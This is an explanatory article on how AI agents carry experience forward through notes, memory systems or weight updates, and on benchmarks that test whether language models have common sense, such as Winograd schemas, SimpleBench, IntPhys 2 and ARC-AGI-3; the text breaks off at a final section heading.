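Most of the measured gains are on long inputs. When Feng and colleagues trained models with 4 billion weights from scratch, their method raised the score on long-text tests at 16,000 tokens from 6.6% to 20.0%. On five tests of common sense and general knowledge, scores rose or fell by less than a point. Those tests use short questions, which give the model almost nothing to learn from, so they don't show whether it could pick up a skill from longer practice.

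A different form of test-time training does help with hard new problems. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them before solving it. This practice depends on being able to check mathematical work automatically. But Tandon and colleagues note that systems of this kind reset after each problem, so what they learn from one doesn't help with the next.

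The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion weights, while the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion. The in-place results show no clear trend with size. At 64,000 tokens, the gains were 4.4, 2.1 and 2.7 points for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Those three models also differ in their original training, so the gains are weak evidence of what the method would add to a much larger model.

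## Can notes and long contexts replace learning in the weights?

Most AI agents keep their weights fixed and store their experience as text. An agent that edits a magazine, for example, can reread its earlier sessions or its notes on them. Because the weights don't change, new experience doesn't overwrite what the model already knows, and a person can correct mistakes in the notes. But retrieving old facts is only part of learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the benefit of experience must also survive delays and interference, that the agent must be able to revise what it stored, and that the experience must help with new tasks.

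### Five ways to carry experience forward

The simplest method keeps the full history in the context window. It loses nothing until the window is full, but the model must reread the whole history in every session. If each article adds 5,000 tokens, the history reaches a million tokens after 200 articles, enough to fill some of the largest windows. In June 2026, Anthropic set the price of its model Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens, so reading that history once would cost $10. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but this doesn't make the window bigger.

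Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex automatically shorten a long history, a step known as compaction. The agent must choose what to keep before it knows what later tasks will require. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a finding that compaction lost 60% of the facts in a model's context.

Retrieval keeps the context short, but the search has to find the right record. The memory system Mem0 extracts facts from each step of a task and looks up the closest matches at the next step. A search for advice on tidying a paragraph that ends "see page 12" may well miss a note that the magazine no longer has a print edition, which makes the page reference obsolete. A search can also return records that don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule that a coding agent learned from one kind of bug may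 later enter its prompts for other kinds.

Notes in a file take less computation to read than a full history, but they leave out whatever the agent didn't record, and some programs limit the size of the notes. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that the built-in memory of an agent program called Hermes rejects new facts once it is full. On questions about earlier conversations, two models scored 66% and 51% with Hermes's memory, compared with 85% and 91% with Claude Code's notes.

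ACE (agentic context engineering) keeps a playbook of advice. After each task it adds, keeps or drops individual entries, because rewriting the whole playbook each time would tend to make it shorter and vaguer. The extra processing can make ACE expensive to run.

Most of these stores keep changing as the agent works. An agent's reliability can therefore change with age even if its weights stay fixed, as Zhu, Ro and colleagues point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026).

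### A database that changes halfway

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether such agents improve with experience in six domains: software repair, database queries, radio monitoring, epidemiology, sales forecasting and poker. In each domain, the agent works through a series of 12 to 120 problems that share some hidden structure, such as the habits of a poker opponent. Two or three experts per domain checked that the work was realistic and that early problems could help with later ones.

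In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The researchers disguised the database so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew from training. A column named "vrf", for instance, records whether a review is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. If it uses only three, it scores 12/15, or 0.8.

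Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. Asawa said in an August talk (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026) that the researchers tell the agent about the migration. The agent still has to work out which parts of its old knowledge remain correct.

A strong model could score well on all this without learning anything along the way. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once with its experience kept and once with a reset before every problem. They then calculate:

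gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. It has achieved a quarter of the improvement that was possible. The main results, averaged over the six domains, were:

| Model | Method | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
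| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Full history with Sonnet had the highest gain of any system, and the ACE playbook had the highest cost. ACE ran only on GPT-5.4, so it is fairer to compare it with the other GPT-5.4 systems, among which retrieval with Mem0 did as well as full history. The gap between notes and full history is also less certain than it looks. On Snorkel AI's current *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, the notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper, while ACE's is 7.7%, slightly lower than in the paper. The leaderboard still lists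 only the original twelve systems, although the same site has scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other tests.

Asawa and colleagues also looked at the first problem after each change of conditions separately from the problems that followed. The first problem shows how well old knowledge carries over, and the later ones show how quickly a system adapts. Sonnet with the notepad carried over the most knowledge, but full history and Claude Code adapted faster. Asawa suspects that agents may be too confident in what they have written down to revise it readily.

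Some of the failures had little to do with storage. In the sales series, an agent lowered its forecast after learning it was too high, then went back to the original forecast after learning the new one was too low. A person would have tried something in between. In the epidemiology series, an agent dismissed useful data because it seemed to come from a different study, although no such study existed. A larger or better organised memory would probably not have prevented either mistake, because the agents had already received the information they needed.

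A second benchmark, *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found even less difference between history and notes. It gave agents 100 tasks in each of several professional fields, with feedback after each task. For two models in law, finance and healthcare, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.465 when the agent started afresh each time, 0.569 when it kept its history and feedback, and 0.568 when it maintained a library of written skills. The skills helped more with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while full history was often better for open-ended questions. The weakest model in the study, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than a stronger model did but reused them less often.

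### Newer models and longer jobs

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported a test with Slay the Spire, a game in which the player gradually builds a deck of cards. Saving notes in files improved Fable's performance three times as much as it did for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable also reached the game's final act three times as often. The announcement gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how large either improvement was, and Fable may simply be a better player. But the result fits the idea that a more capable model gets more out of its notes.

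Apple's study covers more models and more ordinary work. Jung and colleagues ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays as office assistants, with 346 graded rounds. In Claude Code and Hermes, every model did better with any of the memory systems than with none. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, for example, passed 48.6% of rounds without memory, 60.4% with Claude Code's built-in notes and 74.0% with an added system called Hindsight. But added systems did worse than the built-in notes in 11 of 50 comparisons.

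The best model without a memory system was a version of Gemini 3.7, which scored 63.9% in Claude Code and 73.4% in Hermes. It habitually searched the transcripts of earlier sessions for the rules it needed, which the other models mostly did not do. Those transcripts already contained many of the lessons, so much of the other models' difficulty came from not searching them.

Experience can also save time without improving the final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of research problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits noisy data, most with a 30-minute limit. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from earlier problems, while another started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline,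 their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The two strongest models by final score, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished 0.9 and 0.8 points lower with experience than without it.

Those two models averaged about 80 points without any experience, so some of the problems may have left little room for improvement. Qin and colleagues also ran most of the comparisons only once. Still, half an hour was apparently long enough for a fresh agent to rediscover most of what the experienced one remembered. Reaching the same answer sooner is useful to an employer who pays by the hour, but people usually mean more than that by getting better at a job.

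### Learning from a customer's verdict

In the tests so far, agents mostly had to find patterns for themselves. Tablan and colleagues studied what happens when somebody tells the agent whether it got a case right. Their agents handled requests from simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents from the start. The agents tried each of the 97 tasks four times.

In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Either way, it then wrote down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations. These were the average success rates over all four attempts:

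| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Corrections raised success to 2.6 times the original rate for Mistral Large and 1.6 times for Sonnet. With corrections, Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Without memory, its success rate stayed flat.

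The rules also worked for other models. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with rules written by Sonnet, which was better than with its own. Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules, even though Mistral is much weaker. Notes therefore have an advantage when a firm switches models, because the new model can use the old notes, whereas an adapter trained for one model's weights generally won't fit another's.

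However, the agents learned how to handle particular cases rather than how to work at a bank. They tried every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round the memory held rules from most of the other tasks. Yet first attempts were about as successful with memory as without it. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks have little in common, and they didn't test the agents on new kinds of task. They also work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the study. The feedback the agents received was always correct, unlike feedback from most customers.

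Whether memory helps depends partly on how the tasks relate to each other. To test this, *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ohio State University, compared series of tasks built so that an agent can reuse earlier partial solutions, evidence or ways of working with ordinary series that don't guarantee such overlap. Differences between memory designs hardly showed on the ordinary series and were clearer on the purpose-built ones. On ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

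### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Unlike these studies, the Berkeley group's *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares notes with changes to the weights, using eight methods on the small model Qwen3-8B. It measures how training on one task affects performance on both earlier and later tasks.

Suppose a model learns three tasks in order, and the researchers test it on all three before training and after each stage. In this invented example, the scores are percentages:

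| Tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After task 1 | 70 | 36 | 22 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 65 | 28 |
| After task 3 | 55 | 61 | 50 |

Backward transfer measures forgetting. Forward transfer compares the score on each later task just before the model trains on it with the score at the very start. If R(i, k) is the score on task k after stage i, and there are K tasks:

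backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for tasks 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for tasks 2 to K

In the example, backward transfer is ((55 − 70) + (61 − 65)) ÷ 2 = −9.5 points, so the model forgot. Forward transfer is ((36 − 30) + (28 − 20)) ÷ 2 = +7 points, so each task also gave it a head start on the next. An agent that only memorised answers would show no forward transfer.

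Two of the eight methods, the ACE playbook and GEPA, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Supervised fine-tuning and SDFT, the self-distillation method, train on examples. GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, while SDPO has the model learn from preferences among its own answers. The last two methods are Cartridges and in-place test-time training.

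| Kind of change | Test | Methods that did well | Methods that struggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then company finances, then biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Changed facts | Monthly versions of Wikipedia | GRPO | SDFT, SDPO |
| Gradual drift | Share prices after annual reports, 2015–2020 | SDFT, Cartridges | GEPA, ACE, GRPO |
| Changes the agent makes itself | Chains of actions in an email program | ACE, supervised fine-tuning | The other six not tested |

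The Wikipedia results show that a model can lose old knowledge even when its weights don't change. GEPA learned the changed facts best, with a score of 0.24 out of 1, but its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its rewards depended only on the changed facts, so it wasn't penalized for rewriting the instructions in ways that made the model worse at other questions. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts without a matching loss on the others. The comparison doesn't include retrieval, the obvious way to handle facts that change every month, so it is only weak evidence for putting such facts in the weights.

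Gradual drift was harder to put into words. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report gives very little evidence of this, so the model has to accumulate weak signals from hundreds. GEPA produced generic advice on financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. With SDFT, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing, though by the last stages there were few later years left to test on.

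In the email test, each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. On three-step chains, the ACE playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%, and the fine-tuned model also completed 6.7% of ten-step chains. We can't tell from these figures which method is better, because the models differ in size and the fine-tuned one learned from a stronger model's successes.

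### Where notes are enough

Notes can evidently carry a lesson that someone can state, such as a bank's rule for a certain kind of refund, the format of a price column or the news that a magazine has gone online. Changing the weights worked better for accumulating skills in several subjects and for picking up patterns too faint to notice in any one example. This fits Patel's doubt that written instructions could teach anyone the saxophone. An editor's sense of which jokes to keep is probably one of these faint patterns. But the evidence for changing the weights comes from a model with 8 billion weights, and the Slay the Spire result suggests that notes may help the largest models more.

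A developer can also combine the two by training a model to keep better notes. Jung and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on the first 20 of their simulated workdays, using distillation from a larger teacher model that could see the corrections. The share of the model's saved facts that included a reason for recording them rose from 1.1% before training to 19.6% after. A missing reason led Claude Code to undo Patel's improvement after it summarised its session.

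On the last ten workdays, which the model hadn't trained on, its success rate in Claude Code with Mem0 rose from 10.1% to 21.8%. But in Hermes the rate rose almost as much without any memory system, from 8.4% to 18.5%, so better notes can't explain all of the improvement. Some of what the model learned about office work must have gone into its weights.

Asawa expects developers to keep finding easy improvements in notes and context for another year or two, and weight changes to matter more in the long run. His benchmark can't test the long-run prediction yet, because it includes no systems that update their weights and its longest series has 120 problems. He wants to extend the series to hundreds or thousands of problems, closer to what an editor works through in a few years.

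## Do current models have common sense?

An agent whose notes record that a magazine has stopped printing still has to realise that "see page 12" no longer makes sense. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of common sense for more than a decade, mostly with short written questions. The best models now answer most of these about as well as people do. There is much less evidence about models' physical intuition, social judgement and ability to notice what nobody has mentioned.

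### A trophy and a suitcase

The best-known test of common sense includes the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "large" changes to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Readers usually work this out without noticing. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with such pairs of sentences, and in 2012 he set out the idea more fully with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. He called the pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the first such pair.

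In the test, a program sees one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and must say which of two things the pronoun refers to. Many shortcuts, such as always picking the nearest noun, give the right answer for one sentence of each pair and the wrong answer for the other, so a program using them scores 50% on average. People score about 95%. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one in which either a racecar or a school bus "was going so fast".

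Programs struggled with the test for years. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six entrants scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. Language models reached 72.5% on a set of 273 Winograd sentences in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, did not accept this as proof of common sense. The group included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI. They recalled that Douglas Hofstadter, another cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that the test would attract clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence, and concluded that he was right.

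The successful models had usually trained on similar pronoun problems. Some of the test sentences also broke the rule against word association: 37 of the 273, or 13.6%. In one, a man has sold his house and bought another, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". In 2021, Google claimed 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for moving out of "his new house". But a program that solved all 37 sentences by association and guessed the rest would still score only about 57%:

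(37 + 236 ÷ 2) ÷ 273 ≈ 57%

Word association therefore explains little of the rise to 90%. Answers in the training data are probably a more serious problem, since the schemas had been on the web for years and the trophy sentence had appeared in hundreds of articles. Scoring each sentence separately also inflates the results, because a program that guesses gets half of the sentences right but only a quarter of the pairs. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and others in which models' scores dropped significantly after corrections for leaked answers, superficial cues and sentence-by-sentence scoring. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation.

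### Larger tests and their faults

Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour. For a larger test, WinoGrande (2019), researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar sentences, then removed those with giveaway patterns. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), they repeatedly trained groups of simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarded sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right. This left 12,282 sentences, or 28%. The classifiers worked from a language model's internal representation of each sentence, so they may have used some real knowledge as well as superficial cues.

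At first, the best model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, and people scored 94%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Kocijan and colleagues say that the test's sentences are often flawed. Someone who guesses on an unanswerable sentence is right half the time, so people could score 94% even if as many as 12% of the sentences were unanswerable. That many unanswerable sentences would account for about half of the gap between GPT-4 and a perfect score.

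*HellaSwag* (2019) tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short description. In one example, a woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled other models. By 2023, GPT-4 had matched people's score of about 95%.

But *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports grammatical errors, nonsensical text and questions that a model can answer from the endings alone. A nonsensical wrong ending makes a question too easy, while a mistake in the right ending can make it too hard. A model that picks the most fluent ending without using the description may know very little about the situation described.

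### Questions that invite the wrong answer

SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, tests whether models consider the situation a question describes or respond only to the question's form. One public example gives the number of ice cubes someone puts into a frying pan each minute while an egg is frying in it, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, although the question looks like an arithmetic problem.

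Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, according to its page *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench table in November 2025 with 76.4%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The page's title is out of date because both models scored above the human average, while the page compares people with an earlier Fable model that scored 81.9%.

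However, the models' lead is too small to mean much. The nine people each answered 25 questions, and with only 225 answers in all, chance alone could easily move the human average by five points in either direction. The best models and ordinary people seem about level on these questions.

The car-wash question is a purer test of whether models notice a relevant fact, since they evidently know that a car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that a company called Opper AI put the question to 53 models, and most recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tried six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, and found that reminding the model to think about the task helped much more than giving it extra facts. The model never recommended driving when given the question alone. It did so 30% of the time when given details of the user's car and where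 it was parked, and 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering.

This improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the newer Sonnet 4.6 got the question right 100 times out of 100 with the same kind of instructions. When those instructions were part of longer prompts, like those in commercial products, it was right 0% of the time with one prompt and 30% with another. With the second prompt, six of 20 replies recommended driving. Seven mentioned that the car had to be there, but five of those seven still did not recommend driving.

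A single question is a narrow test, and this one spread so widely online that newer models may have learned the answer in training. *The Model Says Walk* therefore added two scenarios with a hidden requirement. Six of its seven models gave only 9 correct answers to 108 prompts, so the problem goes beyond car washes. But all of these studies date from July 2026 or earlier, before the release of the strongest current models.

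### Videos of impossible events

People also have common sense about things they see. In experiments on infants, researchers show a baby an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measure whether the baby looks at it for longer than at an ordinary one. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted this idea to test AI models with videos of simulated scenes. The models have to tell possible events from impossible ones, based on four principles:

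| Principle | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Permanence | A ball rolls behind a screen and no longer exists |
| Immutability | The ball comes out as a cube |
| Continuity | The ball jumps from one place to another without crossing the space between |
| Solidity | The ball passes through a wall |

Most models performed at chance, which is 50%, while people were almost perfect. The same models showed a basic understanding of what was in the videos, so their low scores weren't simply due to a failure to recognize the objects. The gap between models and people is much larger here than on any recent written test. A model trained on thousands of physics problems can explain why a ball can't pass through a wall, but may fail to detect the error in a video that shows a ball doing so.

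These IntPhys 2 scores are from June 2025, however. The top score on SimpleBench was about 62% then and has since risen by more than 20 points. Models may have improved on IntPhys 2 as well, so its older scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether a player can learn how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built 135 small games for the test. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or both. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They leave out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as flowers, so most everyday knowledge doesn't help.

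The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes:

level score = (typical person's actions ÷ model's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. If the model needs 100, it scores 1%. A model can earn a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person, but not enough to make up for levels it doesn't complete. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%.

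The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, paying each about $130 plus $5 for every game they beat. It says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of 14 beat another. The private games are harder. The "typical person" in the formula is also the median of only those who completed the level, so a model that scores 100% does considerably better than an average member of the public.

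In March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with software that contained a strategy designed by people, so seeing the grid wasn't the main obstacle, at least in some games. On another game, it scored zero even with this software. The foundation therefore excludes such help from its official scores.

It does test models in two general setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from move to move. In the other, it keeps its private reasoning too, and compaction shortens long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for later models:

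| Model | Release (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

People don't forget their reasoning every time they press a key, so the scores in the last column seem to be the fairer comparison. Keeping past work helped more than thinking harder about each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in this setup with its reasoning effort at "none". Overall, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

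Part of this progress may come from practice on similar games. Puzzles from earlier versions of ARC are almost certainly in the training data. When Gemini 3 received such puzzles as grids of numbers, its reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to the numbers, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or include those assignments. The foundation now keeps 110 of the 135 games private and makes them different from the public ones. This prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of games in the same style.

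One comparison from July suggests that this happened. Opus 5 almost quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Still, beating private games at human speed is strong evidence that current models can discover rules nobody has told them. It is less certain how well this ability carries over to other kinds of problems.

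### Social and practical judgement

Most broad tests of common sense include some social questions. In one Winograd schema, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened. "He" refers to Bob if the next sentence says that "he" is hurt, and to Charlie if it says that "he" is ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues note that this schema might not work as well in a culture where college is nearly free.

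SimpleBench also includes social questions. In one, a man needs CPR and the only person nearby is his best friend, who attacked him as a child over his expensive Pokémon collection. Asked whether the friend will help, a model should answer "definitely", but it will get this wrong if it gives too much weight to the old quarrel. The leaderboard combines social questions with those about space, time and tricks of wording into one score, so a model's social judgement could be much better or worse than that score suggests.

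Questions like these need an answer that almost everybody accepts, which rules out most of the hard cases. For example, sensible colleagues would disagree about when an editor should tell a regular contributor that her column is ending, how much to explain and whether to offer her other work. A multiple-choice test would also give the model a list of options, when much of the skill lies in thinking of them. These tests therefore measure social and practical judgement less well than other parts of common sense, and the scores don't show whether models have caught up with people.

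Everyday facts in short passages are much easier to test, and models are now so close to people that the older tests can hardly separate them. ARC-AGI-3 is a good measure of how well models discover unfamiliar rules, and the best models beat the typical successful player if they keep their reasoning. IntPhys 2 is a good test of physical intuition but needs newer scores. The evidence is mixed on whether models notice unstated facts. The best models are level with people on SimpleBench, where every question is a puzzle and the prompt is short. But the car-wash experiments suggest that a model could still miss the same kind of fact in the middle of a long set of instructions, where an office assistant would usually encounter it.

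## Why do models that solve research problems still miss obvious things?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it a day later, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports. In July of that year, *The Model Says Walk* tested ten models on questions such as whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On that question, the average model correctly chose driving only 46% of the time.

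Those ten models were older and weaker than the one that helped with the proof, which explains part of the contrast. But several were already good at advanced mathematics, and a person with that ability would take the car. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers have offered several explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

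### What people don't write down

People tend to write about unusual things and leave out what everyone knows, a pattern researchers call reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* (2013), using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, while "was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". If a program used these counts to estimate how often things happen, its estimate for murder would be about four times its estimate for breathing.

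Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that small, early language models exaggerated such distortions. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested larger models on 198 objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots. Choosing the colour that books mention most often with each object is right 43.9% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3 was right 82.3% of the time after seeing five examples, although it had learned only from text. Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out that it remembered longer passages that state the colour.

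The bias is more persistent in captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion web images, describe where one thing is in relation to another. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat to the left of a dog". The researchers compared 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and found that neither larger models nor more data made it better at spatial relations.

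Asking people to state the obvious was more effective. Under the instructions for a standard dataset, 2 of 100 new captions mentioned something that was absent from the picture. When the researchers asked for such details, 52 did. They also fine-tuned a model on data with far more counting, which raised its counting score modestly, from 49.8% to 54.4%.

Developers can therefore reduce reporting bias by collecting different data, and some probably have. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion weights, scored 98.3% on the spatial test, where the CLIP models scored about 30%. Reporting bias is also a poor explanation of the tyre error, because these models can easily explain that new tyres go on a car.

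### Cues that are usually right

In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer instead of on what makes the answer right. A short distance is such a cue, since walking is nearly always sensible when a place is 50 metres away. *BrainBench* argues that models have learned this pattern from millions of examples and fail to activate the knowledge that should override it.

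*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested this with 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each question also includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to everyday performance because the researchers selected questions that made a model fail.

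Sometimes a model noticed the problem but went along with the plan anyway. The researchers took these cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. Each model got more than 90% right. The researchers conclude that models have the knowledge but don't use it. That seems plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it because the models had already noticed the problem in these cases. We can learn little from it about the many answers in which a model noticed nothing.

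*The Model Says Walk* measured the shortcut more directly. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score for seven open models:

score = ln(probability of "walk" ÷ probability of "drive")

For the car wash, the scores fell with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. For example, if a short distance adds 8 to the score and the need for the car subtracts 5, the score is 3 and the model favours walking by about 20 to 1, because e³ ≈ 20. If a model treated the car as essential, its score would be below zero at every distance. Six of the models switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but largely because it had little preference for walking on any trip. Even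 for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9.

A model can therefore give the right answer for a bad reason. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. Changing a couch to a lamp, for instance, removes the need for a vehicle. They then calculated each model's selectivity, which is how often it allows for a hidden requirement that applies, minus how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply:

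| | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

The researchers calculated selectivity before rounding. Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the first column, but it also allowed for the requirement in 18% of the cases where it should have ignored it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as people, although the researchers kept only pairs on which their raters largely agreed, which inflates the human score. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as with the tyres. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of those questions right.

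These pairs also cast doubt on some apparent fixes. The researchers tried three extra instructions, such as to list the necessary conditions first, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by about 4 points. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports that a similar instruction helped a lot, but every question in that test contains a trap, so a model that simply treated every question as a trap would also score better.

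### Practice that a computer can mark

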